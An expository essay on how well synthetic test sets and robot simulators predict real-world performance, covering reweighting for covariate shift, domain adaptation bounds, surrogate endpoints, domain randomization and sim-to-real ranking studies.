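| Program | Clean pages | Photographs | Score if 90% are clean | Score if 40% are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 92.5 | 80.0 |
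| B | 90 | 82 | 89.2 | 85.2 |

The last two columns are weighted averages. If qₖ is the share of real post that is of kind k, and sᵢₖ is program i's score on synthetic pages of that kind, the forecast is

Fᵢ = Σₖ qₖ sᵢₖ

With 90% clean pages, A scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5. A scores higher than B when more than 12/17 of the pages, or about 71%, are clean, and B scores higher when the share is below that. A test set with nine clean pages for every photograph would therefore lead a firm whose suppliers mostly send phone photographs to choose the wrong program, even if every test page were perfectly realistic.

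Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but a given input is as hard as before and has the same correct answer. The firm can correct for it with little work, because it can find the shares qₖ by sorting a month's post by kind of page, without transcribing any of it. But it also needs the score for each kind of page, so a supplier that reports only an average of 92.5 has not given it enough to make the correction. This is one reason Reynolds wants a study to preserve the distinctions that a later claim will depend on.

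Reweighting also works only if the test set includes every kind of page found in the field. Suppose the post is 40% clean pages, 52% photographs and 8% handwritten invoices, but the generator makes no handwritten ones. Reweighting can't fill in that 8%, but the firm can still bound each program's score by assuming that it reads either none or all of the handwritten invoices correctly. A would then score between 74.4 and 82.4, and B between 78.6 and 86.6. Each score is uncertain by eight points, but the ranking is fairly safe, since A could overtake B only by reading handwritten invoices correctly at a rate 53 percentage points higher than B's.

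A milder problem arises when a kind of page is rare in the set but common in the post, because reweighting then gives a few pages most of the weight. If 60% of the post is photographs, A's reweighted score has a standard error of about 2.8 points on a set of 900 clean pages and 100 photographs, whereas it would be 1.2 points with 400 clean pages and 600 photographs. The firm can easily fix this in a synthetic set by generating more photographs.

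### When the cases themselves differ

Now suppose that real photographs are harder to read than the generated ones. A reads 65% of the real ones correctly instead of 70%, and B reads 62% instead of 82%. For a firm with 40% clean pages, the reweighted forecast was 80.0 for A and 85.2 for B, but the field scores are 77.0 and 73.2. The firm counted its post correctly, but the forecast is still too high for both programs and ranks them in the wrong order. The firm could not have detected these errors from the synthetic scores.

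In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when this kind of correction is valid. In their first example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. The researchers can average the effects for each Los Angeles age group, weighted by New York's age distribution, which is the same calculation as the firm's. This is valid only if people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim call a result "transportable" if it can be computed for the new population from the original experiment plus observations of the new population.

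To make such assumptions visible, they draw a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square marked S points to whatever may work differently in the two populations. For the firm's first forecast, the diagram would be

program → correct reading ← kind of page ← S

The S points to the kind of page because the mix of pages differs between the generated set and the post. No S points to "correct reading", which is a strong assumption because it means each program is as likely to read a generated photograph correctly as a real one. If an S pointed directly to "correct reading", the synthetic scores couldn't be transported, and the firm would have to measure performance on real pages.

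Sometimes a finer description of the cases rescues the calculation. Suppose the generated photographs are easier only because fewer of them are blurred.

| Program | Sharp photographs | Blurred photographs | Generated photographs (80% sharp) | Real photographs (30% sharp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 62 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 82 | 62 |

The arrow from S now goes to blur, and the firm can reweight by blur as it did by kind of page. For B this gives 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62, the true figure for real photographs. Because the blur of each page was recorded, the firm can now choose the right program using the same synthetic pages that misled it before. But if real photographs also show creased paper, and the generator never draws creases, reweighting by blur fails again.

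Reweighting by something that is only correlated with the cause can make a result less accurate. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers don't know people's ages and use language proficiency as a stand-in. If the two cities differ in proficiency because New Yorkers are older, the result may need adjusting. If New Yorkers are the same age and just learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies as it is, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ to decide whether to adjust. The firm would have the same problem if it couldn't measure blur and used file size instead, because blurred photographs compress into smaller files. A real photograph's file may also be small because an email program shrank it.

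Anyone who applies a synthetic score to real mail makes these assumptions, even a firm that only wants to buy software, and whether or not they write them down. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A test set's maker who warns that "results may not generalize" has declared a threat. Stating that the scores should carry over for equally blurred photographs would be more useful, because a reader could check that.

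### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid assuming any particular relation between the two sets of data. In return they get an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate. They consider classifiers that make a yes-or-no decision, such as a spam filter built on one group's email and then used by somebody else. For the firm, the decision could be whether a page is an invoice. With S now standing for the source (the synthetic pages) and T for the target (the real ones), the bound is

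ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

The left side is the error rate of classifier h on real pages, which the firm wants to know. The first term on the right is its error rate on synthetic pages.

The middle term, ½ d_HΔH, measures how much the synthetic pages, D_S, differ from the real ones, D_T, for the purpose of classification. It is the largest difference between how often two classifiers disagree on synthetic pages and how often they disagree on real ones, over all pairs in H, the class of classifiers under consideration. A difference between the two sets of pages doesn't count if it affects the output of no classifier in H.

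The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of synthetic and real error that any one classifier in H can achieve. If invoices differ from other letters in one way on synthetic pages and in another way on real ones, no classifier can do well on both, and λ will be large.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On real pages, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d_HΔH higher than the rate on synthetic pages. On synthetic pages, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound, because h*'s error rates on real and synthetic pages sum to λ.

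If h has a 5% error rate on synthetic pages, the middle term is 0.10, and λ is 0.04, then h has at most a 19% error rate on real pages. The same proof with the two sets exchanged shows that the real error rate also can't be more than 14 percentage points below the synthetic one. So the proof guarantees that two classifiers will rank the same way on real pages only if their synthetic error rates differ by more than 28 points, and with a gap that large the choice is usually obvious already.

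In practice the firm wouldn't know these numbers. To find λ, it would need correct answers for real pages, and with those it could measure the error directly. Researchers often assume that λ is tiny. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites earlier work in which this assumption failed. A network trained so that its internal features looked alike for both sets of data had a much higher λ than an ordinary pre-trained network. Making synthetic and real data hard to tell apart can therefore destroy information that a classifier needs.

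The middle term doesn't require correct answers, and one can approximate a divergence of this type by training a classifier to tell synthetic pages from real ones. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most useful classes, however, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which two types of classifier yield very different divergences for the same data. A sample of pages also yields only an estimate, so Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance for chance,

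4 √[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where m is the number of pages from each set, d measures how flexible the class H is (its VC dimension), and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. For a very simple class with d = 10, a sample of 10,000 pages from each set and a risk of 5%, the allowance is 0.57. Getting it down to 0.05 would take about two million pages from each set. Modern document readers are vastly more flexible than this, so the bound would probably permit any error rate up to 100%.

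Even with all the terms known, the bound wouldn't help the firm choose a classifier. It adds the same amount to every classifier's synthetic error, so the upper limits would be in the same order as the synthetic scores. The bound does explain why good synthetic results and realistic pages aren't enough, since neither reveals λ.

### Shifts that all systems share

Ash and Birch changed places because the synthetic set overstated Ash's score by more than Birch's. A simple formula separates such unequal shifts from the ones that all systems share. Write the score of system i in setting j as

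sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much better or worse system i is than average, and bⱼ is how much easier or harder setting j is. The interaction cᵢⱼ is whatever remains, the part of the score that depends on this system being in this setting. Subtracting B's field score from A's removes μ and bⱼ:

s_A,field − s_B,field = (a_A − a_B) + (c_A,field − c_B,field)

The ranking does not carry over when the interaction favours the weaker system by more than the gap between the two systems' averages. With the photographs above, A averages 67.5 over the two settings and B averages 72.0, so B leads by 4.5 points. Real photographs are harder for both, but the interaction there is +3.75 for A and −3.75 for B. A therefore gains 7.5 points on B and is 3 points ahead on real photographs.

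Campbell and Stanley describe threats to external validity in the same terms. They imagine a teaching experiment in a school that volunteered for it, where staff morale is probably high. If high morale raises the treated and untreated pupils' results equally, the comparison is unaffected. The finding is at risk only if the new method works better with enthusiastic teachers than it would elsewhere. They expect such interactions to be more likely when the schools differ markedly.

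An interaction can leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose real pages double every program's error rate, so that one program goes from 5% to 10% and another from 8% to 16%. The gap grows from 3 percentage points to 6, which counts as an interaction in the formula, but the first program still makes fewer errors.

Estimating the interaction between program and setting requires testing at least two programs in both settings, so synthetic scores alone aren't enough. Paired comparisons on simulated and real scans measure it directly. Without such a study, one can still look for reasons to expect an interaction. Two releases of the same program will probably react to blur in similar ways, so their ranking is more likely to carry over than that of two programs with different designs. A program trained on pages from the same generator as the test set has an advantage on that set that it will lose in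 the field.

### Raising the score without improving the outcome

A developer who uses a synthetic set to improve a program, not just to rank finished systems, assumes that when a change raises the score, the program has become better at its job. Medical researchers make the same inference with surrogate endpoints, measurements used in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives high blood pressure as a well-accepted case. Lowering it has no immediate benefit that patients would notice, but trials have amply shown that it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. Makers of new blood-pressure drugs therefore only had to show that their drugs lower blood pressure.

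The same reasoning failed for irregular heartbeats. Ventricular arrhythmias were associated with cardiac deaths, and a new drug reduced the arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. In later trials, patients on the drug were significantly more likely to die of heart problems. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment worsens the true outcome even though it improves a surrogate that correlates with that outcome.

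Something similar could easily happen with invoices. Across a dozen programs, synthetic and field scores may correlate strongly because the programs built on larger models do better on both. If a developer then trained one program on generated pages, its synthetic score might rise from 88 to 95 while its accuracy on real invoices fell from 70% to 67%, because it now relies on the total being at the bottom right. The correlation came from differences in model size, so it didn't predict the effect of changing the training data.

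The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict requirement that would rule this out. A surrogate must be associated with the true outcome and capture the treatment's effect on that outcome. For the synthetic set, this means that any change that affects accuracy on real invoices must do so through abilities the set measures. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. The same is probably true for a test set, since no generator covers every kind of invoice that arrives in the post.

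*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a more practical, two-level check that cancer researchers use. They test whether the surrogate correlates with the final outcome in individual patients, and whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome across trials. Disease-free survival passed this check as a substitute for overall survival in colon cancer patients who had drug treatment after surgery. Tumour shrinkage and the time until the disease progresses did not pass in most advanced solid tumours.

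A developer could apply the second check to past versions of a program by recording how much each change raised the synthetic score and how much it raised accuracy on real pages. A high correlation between synthetic and real scores across ten finished programs can't replace this record. The record would apply only to the kinds of change it contains. If it covers only moves to a larger model, it is weak evidence about training on generated pages, much as a surrogate endpoint that works in colon cancer may not work in another tumour.

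The relation can also change because people rely on it. Pearl and Bareinboim describe how, once cholesterol counts as a surrogate for heart disease, drug makers rush to sell substances that lower it. Researchers then have to work out a drug's effect again in a population where cholesterol levels have changed for new reasons. Similarly, if suppliers start tuning their programs to the firm's generator, the firm will have to measure the correlation between synthetic and field scores again, because the old figure came from programs that were not tuned to the generator.

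## What does domain randomization in robotics show about test sets?

A supplier that tunes its invoice reader to the firm's generator spoils the generator as a test. Robotics researchers tune their systems to a generator on purpose. They train a robot's software in simulation, because practice on a real machine is slow and can damage it, and then test the software on a real robot. Many of their successes depend on domain randomization, which means varying a simulator's appearance or physics at random so that reality falls within the range of variation. Domain randomization is a training method, so these successes don't show that simulated scores are reliable. A robot can learn a lot from simulated scenes even if its scores on them are a poor guide to its later performance.

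### Training on pictures that don't look real

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network only on simulated pictures to locate a simple shape, such as a cone or cube, on a table from a single webcam picture. For each training picture, the simulator put the object in a random place with up to ten other objects around it, and covered the objects, table, floor and robot with random colours, blends of two colours or checkerboards. It also changed the number, position and shininess of the lights, moved the camera by a few centimetres, tilted it slightly and added random noise to the picture.

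The resulting images don't look like a real room, and they don't need to. If the simulated cube were always brown and the table always white, the network could learn to look for a brown patch, and it would fail on a real cube of another colour. When the colours change at random, the network can't use them to locate the object. It can still use outlines and perspective, which work the same way in a real room. Tobin and colleagues write that with enough variety, the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation". With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell considerably when they used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

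On 480 real webcam pictures, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. On the simulated training pictures, the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the simulated figure understated the real error by a factor of three to five. Tobin and colleagues also held back some simulated pictures to check that the networks weren't just memorizing the others. That check can't detect whether a network relies on something all the simulated pictures share.

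They also trained a network on images without any surrounding objects. On real pictures of an object by itself, its error was 1.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for the full method. With other objects on the table, its error was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm. If the test pictures had shown only single objects, the two networks would have looked almost equally good. Such a test would have had the under-representation that Messick warned about, even though its pictures were real.

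### Randomized physics

In 1995, Jakobi and others added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a learned behaviour from simulation to a real robot, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021). More recently, researchers have varied the simulated physics directly. The best-known example is OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand, which learned in simulation to turn a cube in its fingers. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) lists what varied in that simulation, including object size, masses, friction, joint damping and motor strength.

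These results are all about training. A training set is useful if the robot works afterwards, even if scores on it don't predict real-world performance. In *InstructMove*, a test of whether robots follow spoken-style instructions such as "grasp the mug", Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using simulation for training and using it for testing. After training on 200 simulated demonstrations with randomized lighting, tabletops and starting poses, a real robot arm reached for the right object in 26 of 50 trials, compared with 19 of 50 after training on 200 real demonstrations. It lifted the object 11 times in both cases. The simulated demonstrations were therefore at least as useful for training as the real ones. Yet the researchers write that their experiments don't establish whether scores or rankings in the simulator track those on a real robot.

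### Nearly perfect on synthetic images, poor on photographs

An experiment on industrial parts shows how much the value of data for training can differ from its value for testing. In *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications*, Horváth, Erdős and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to find ten parts, including brackets, a pipe clamp and a ball, and tested it on 190 photographs. They measured accuracy by mAP50, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds each part, names it correctly and raises few false alarms. A detection counts only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

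In the best recipe for training images, most surfaces had random textures, and software then added speckles and blur (the "post-processing"). The researchers also tried leaving out each step and both. They trained three detectors per recipe, with these average results:

| Training images | mAP50 on photographs |
|---|---|
| Textures and post-processing | 83.2 |
| Post-processing only | 63.5 |
| Textures only | 55.9 |
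| Neither | 10.8 |

The average score on synthetic validation images, which were new images from the same kind of generator, was 99.84. Horváth and colleagues don't give a separate synthetic score for each recipe. They subtract the best and worst real scores from this average to get reality gaps of 16.7 and 89.0 points, respectively, so they evidently consider it typical of both recipes. If it is the plain average over the four recipes, none of them can have scored below 99.36.

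A developer with only the synthetic images would therefore have expected an almost perfect detector from any of the recipes. The synthetic scores were 17 to 89 points higher than the scores on the photographs. They were no use for ranking the recipes, because they were all close to 100, while the scores on the photographs differed by as much as 72 points. They also did not show which parts would be hard to detect. Detectors trained with the best recipe scored close to 100 on every part in the synthetic images. On the photographs, they scored 99.7 on the pipe clamp but only 51.6 on a part called the bonnet, which they often mistook for a similar part. They scored 45.3 on one kind of bracket, partly because they mistook pieces of the camera stand, which never appeared in the generated images, for brackets.

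Each detector's validation images came from the same recipe as its training images, so a detector that depended on clean, evenly coloured surfaces could score well when both sets had them. Testing all the detectors on the same textured and speckled images would probably have exposed the weakest ones, which had been trained without speckles. But it would still have overestimated how well the detectors trained with the best recipe did on photographs. They had trained on textures and speckles, and they scored close to 100 on new images of the same kind but 17 points lower on photographs. Randomizing a test does little to make it predictive if the system has already trained on the same variations.

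The exact labels that come with synthetic images can mislead too. Horváth and colleagues computed bounding boxes either loosely, from the corners of a three-dimensional box around each part, or tightly, from every point on the part's surface. Detectors trained with the loose boxes scored only 33.1 on the photographs, where people had drawn tight boxes by hand. A synthetic test set labeled with the same loose boxes would have counted these detectors' boxes as correct.

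One comparison had the same result on synthetic and real images. Faster R-CNN, a different detector design, was behind on both, scoring 86.0 on synthetic images and 57.3 on photographs. But among its three training runs, the one with the lowest synthetic score (85.8) had the highest real score (66.7), while the one with the highest synthetic score (86.4) scored 55.4 on photographs. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the general point that a synthetic set can separate very different systems and still fail to rank closely related ones correctly.

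A small amount of real data was more informative, even when it came from another task. In *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) took 250 real pictures of three coloured cubes and measured how precisely a network could locate the cubes after training on different kinds of randomized images. They then used the same kinds of randomization to train policies for seven tasks on a real robot arm, such as straightening a rope or sweeping up foam cubes. With simple image adjustments alone, the network misplaced the cubes by about 7 cm and the robot failed at every attempt. They then added random textures, random lighting and object colours, and small camera changes, in that order. Each addition reduced the error on the cubes and increased the robot's average success, which reached about nine in ten. Most of the seven tasks involved cubes,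 but the errors on the cube pictures also gave the correct ranking of the training methods for straightening the rope, which didn't involve cubes.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the best of many candidates on simulated scenes produces an inflated score even when the simulator is accurate. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. Let θ stand for a candidate policy and ξ for a simulated world, with its own masses, friction and delays. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected score in that world, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over n worlds drawn at random. The bias is

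b = E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

The first term is the score the winner gets, on average, on the worlds used to choose it. The second is the score of the truly best policy over all possible worlds. The bias can't be negative, because in any sample of worlds the winner scores at least as well as the truly best policy.

Suppose that half of all floors are slippery and half are rough. One walking policy succeeds 80% of the time on slippery floors and 40% on rough ones, and a second policy does the reverse, so both have a true success rate of 60%. If the developer tests them on one simulated floor, one of the policies will score 80% whichever kind of floor it is. If the developer uses two floors chosen at random, the higher score will be 80% when the floors are the same kind and 60% when they differ. These cases are equally likely, so the higher score averages 70%.

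| Floors simulated | Winner's average score | True score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 60 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 60 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 61.6 | 60 | 1.6 |

Each policy's score is right on average, but picking the top scorer introduces error because the developer chooses whichever policy happened to do best on the sampled floors. This error grows with the number of candidates. If 20 policies all have a true success rate of 60%, and each makes one independent attempt in each of 25 worlds, the best score will average about 78%. With 400 worlds, it would still average about 65%.

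Testing the winner again in worlds that weren't used to choose it removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of the simulator's faults, which are the same in every world it generates. For example, simulators often understate friction, so a policy trained in one may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Increasing n shrinks the bias in the formula towards zero but doesn't reduce the error from friction.

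Choosing a detector by its score on real data inflates that score in the same way. Horváth and colleagues trained a detector with their best recipe twelve times, each with a different random seed. Their abstract reports a score of 86.3 on photographs cropped to the work surface, which is the highest of the twelve. The average is 81.2. The highest-scoring detector may really be somewhat better than the others, but a user who repeats the recipe once should expect about 81.

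### When the test itself is random

A randomized test scores a system over many random variations of a scene. The average score depends on how often each variation occurs, just as the invoice programs' averages depended on the share of photographs. Even if the score for every variation is exactly right, the average can be a poor forecast unless each variation is as common in the test as in the field, or somebody reweights the scores to match the field.

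Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, a simulated test for humanoid robots, randomize at test time in this way. They ran twelve policies on 100 household tasks that the policies had trained on, at three levels of disturbance. "Low" changes textures and lighting, "Mid" also changes the camera and the shading of materials, and "High" adds stray objects, lens distortion and a different robot colour. The top two policies, XR-1 and DM0.5, had these success rates in per cent:

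| Level | XR-1 | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80.6 | 75.1 |
| Mid | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| High | 55.0 | 62.8 |
| Average | 69.0 | 70.2 |

DM0.5 ranks first overall because the researchers weight the three levels equally. XR-1 would rank first if the Low level made up more than about 45% of the test and the other two levels split the rest evenly. Nobody knows which mix is closer to a real home. In a small trial on a physical robot, three of the twelve policies ranked in the same order as in simulation, but DM0.5 wasn't among them. The average is therefore a poor way to choose between these two policies, although a buyer who knows the conditions in the building can use the individual rows.

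Randomized tests are much better at showing how sensitive a system is to a change. Wang and colleagues started each disturbed attempt from the same position as an undisturbed one, so the starting position couldn't explain a drop in success. A policy called PRTS completed 34.3% of the longer, multi-stage tasks in the undisturbed scenes. New textures and lighting reduced this to 4.1%. A test without disturbances would have ranked PRTS sixth of twelve on these tasks and given no sign that a different wall colour or lamp might make it fail.

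The cause of a performance loss is clearest when only one thing changes. Garcia and colleagues tested two policies this way on their real robot, one trained in randomized simulation and the other on 150 real demonstrations. In the usual scene, both stacked one cube on another in 20 of 20 attempts. After the researchers spread a patterned cloth on the table, the simulation-trained policy still succeeded 20 times, but the other succeeded only once. Moving the cameras lowered their successes to 11 and 8, respectively. A simulator can repeat such a test with hundreds of cloths. The levels in LocoManiLab combine several changes, so we can't tell from its results whether stray objects, lens distortion or the robot's colour caused the losses at the High level.

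### How wide the ranges should be

The main argument for wide ranges is that the test maker doesn't know the field conditions exactly, and a wide range is more likely to include them. Even a single robot's physical properties vary over time with temperature, humidity and wear, according to a 2020 survey by Zhao and colleagues. Wide ranges also show where a system starts to fail and separate systems that look equally good under normal conditions, such as the two cube-stacking policies.

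However, a wide range also fills the test with conditions that may never occur, and those conditions affect the average score and the ranking. Some variations even make the task impossible. When Garcia and colleagues varied the colours of their cubes too much during training, the network confused one cube with another. If a test turned the red cube green, the instruction "pick up the red cube" would be impossible to mark, and a system would lose points for a fault in the question. Too much camera movement also hurt training, whereas the range of lighting made little difference, so the right range has to be found separately for each factor.

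Adding more kinds of variation doesn't always help. Horváth and colleagues tried eight ways of covering parts of their training images with random shapes, and all eight lowered the score on photographs. It's also hard to test every combination of variations. Ten factors with three settings each make 59,049 combinations, so a test maker has to sample them and can easily miss a harmful one.

Widening the randomization doesn't help with a factor that the simulator leaves out or models badly. In one of Garcia and colleagues' real trials, the robot gripped a nut by the end of its handle and the nut swung round under its own weight. This didn't happen in their simulator because its friction wasn't realistic enough. Varying the textures, lights and cameras, however widely, would not have produced that failure.

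It makes sense to use two sets of ranges and report their results separately. Varying one factor at a time over a wide range is good for finding weaknesses, but the average result should not serve as a forecast. A forecast needs ranges and frequencies of conditions taken from the place where the robot will work. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, note that standard domain randomization ignores data already recorded on the real system, and they study methods that fit the distribution of simulator settings to that data. They use the fitted distribution for training, but a test maker could also use it to decide how often each condition should appear in the test.

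## Do simulators rank robots as real trials do?

Policies may score differently in simulation than on a real robot, even when the simulator is tuned to that robot. Researchers check for this by pairing simulated trials with real ones. One of the earliest thorough comparisons found almost no agreement between the two, largely because of one rule in the simulated physics.

### Sliding along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether the results of a 2019 navigation competition, held entirely in a simulator called Habitat, would hold on a real robot. The task was to drive to a point given as a distance and a direction. The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three arrangements, scanned each one with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine learned navigation models each drove the same 15 routes three times in the scans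 and three times on a small wheeled robot, for 810 runs in all. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Eight of the nine models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. On a stricter score that gives more credit for shorter paths, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

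When a simulated robot drove into a wall in Habitat, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games do this because it feels smooth to a human player. The models had learned to exploit the sliding by pressing into an obstacle and slipping round the corner. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, so a slide round a corner counted as a short cut through the wall, and some paths were measured as shorter than the shortest possible one. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

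Kadian and colleagues then tried Habitat with sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulated and real results agreed best with sliding off and no movement error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five. The researchers needed no new real runs because they could compare every simulator setting with the same real results.

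The correlation of 0.844 is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine models and real runs on which they report it. This is the winner's bias that Muratore and colleagues described for policies. Turning sliding off is justified independently, since the real robot can't slide, but removing the movement error is not, because real robots don't move exactly as told. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the error model they used doesn't fit their lab.

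Averaging their path scores by type of sensor shows what the change did and didn't repair.

| What the model sees | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth from a depth camera | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from a colour picture | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Colour picture only | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Turning sliding off brought the simulated scores of six of the nine models to within 0.04 of their real scores. The simulated scores of the other three, which estimate depth from colour pictures, went from slightly too high on average to 0.13 too low. These three then tied with the colour-only models in simulation, although they were clearly better on the robot. Perhaps the depth estimator works less well in scanned rooms than in real ones.

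The paper states that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but the three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. Sliding did more harm to the simulator's accuracy. With sliding switched on, the simulator overstated the scores of the models trained with it by 0.16 on average and those of the other models by 0.08, the kind of difference that put Ash ahead of Birch.

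### Homes and tabletops

A lab room with cardboard boxes is easier to simulate than a real home. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet and colleagues (2023) sent robots to look for household objects in six homes without a map. A policy trained to go directly from camera images to movements succeeded in 77% of simulated attempts but only 23% of real ones. A modular system, which splits the job into parts such as recognizing objects and building a map, succeeded in 90% of real attempts. The researchers attributed the first policy's drop to differences between simulated and real images. They also found that systems failed for different reasons in simulation than in real homes.

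Robot arms are harder to simulate than wheeled robots because they have to touch objects. In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues, who introduced the MMRV, built a simulator called SIMPLER to test arm policies trained on real data. They pasted a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated arm and objects. Simulated results followed real ones well for the policies of the time, but according to Jain and colleagues, they no longer do for recent policies. The photograph also shows the wrong view once the camera moves, and most current policies use a camera on the robot's wrist.

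### Scenes rebuilt from video

Jain and colleagues' system, PolaRiS, rebuilds the whole scene in three dimensions, so it can draw the view from any camera. The user slowly films the room with a printed marker board in view to set the scale. Software works out where the camera was in each frame and represents the room as many small, flat, coloured discs, which it adjusts until the drawn views match the video. It also derives a solid surface from the discs, which a physics engine uses to simulate collisions. The robot has its own discs, attached to the parts of the arm so that they move with it. Another program generates 3D models of the loose objects from photographs.

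PolaRiS recreated six real scenes from two universities in simulation, with tasks such as stacking blocks or putting scissors in a container. It tested vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several came from Physical Intelligence's π family. Each policy made 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per task, and scored points for partial progress. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.9 on average and 0.81 in the worst scene. Average PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with results from RoboArena, in which several institutions test policies on real robots. However, RoboArena includes soft objects and complicated contacts that PolaRiS doesn't cover.

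Jain and colleagues got these figures only after briefly training every policy further on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. Without this extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes, which shared no objects with the test scenes. A few hundred training steps improved agreement, and 1,000 made it consistently good, but much longer training made it worse.

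After 50,000 steps of training on LIBERO, a widely used set of hand-built simulated tasks, nearly all of the same policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, though on real robots they ranged from poor to very good. Each policy made 4,500 attempts, enough to estimate its LIBERO score to within about one percentage point, but the scores were still almost useless for telling a good policy from a bad one.

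### Three simulators and the same five policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compares three simulators, SIMPLER and the newer REALM and VLA-Arena. The same five policies, three from the π family and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, attempted up to nine tabletop tasks in the simulators and on a real arm. The researchers varied the tasks in four ways: changing the lighting or blurring the image, moving the objects, rewording the instruction, or substituting objects the policy hadn't seen. The table gives Spearman's rho between the simulated and real rankings.

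| Simulator | Image | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 |

REALM has the best average, but it ranks only five policies. Of the 120 possible orders of five policies, 14 would give a rho of 0.7 or higher, so a random order could reach that level too. The real results are also uncertain, because each combination of policy, task and disturbance had five real attempts, or about 45 for each success rate in the ranking. For two policies that both succeed about half the time, the difference in success rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so some of the real ranks could easily change in a second trial.

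A buyer may also not care about the average rho. REALM and VLA-Arena both ranked π0.5 first under every disturbance. On the real arm, it came first under three of the four disturbances and lost to the newer GR00T model when the images changed. A buyer who wanted only the best policy would have chosen π0.5 using either simulator, and would have made the same choice from its good reputation alone.

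The study also checks the failure pattern, which few others do. For each policy, it rates the damage from disturbance d as

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

where S_d is the success rate under that disturbance, and S_max and S_min are the policy's highest and lowest rates across the disturbances. The mildest disturbance gets 0 and the most harmful gets 1. On the real arm, new objects did the most damage (1.00 on average), followed by a changed layout (0.68), rewording (0.24) and changed images (0.01). REALM had the same order, with 1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.00. In VLA-Arena a changed layout was the worst disturbance and new objects scored only 0.30, so a developer using it would have worked on the wrong problem first.

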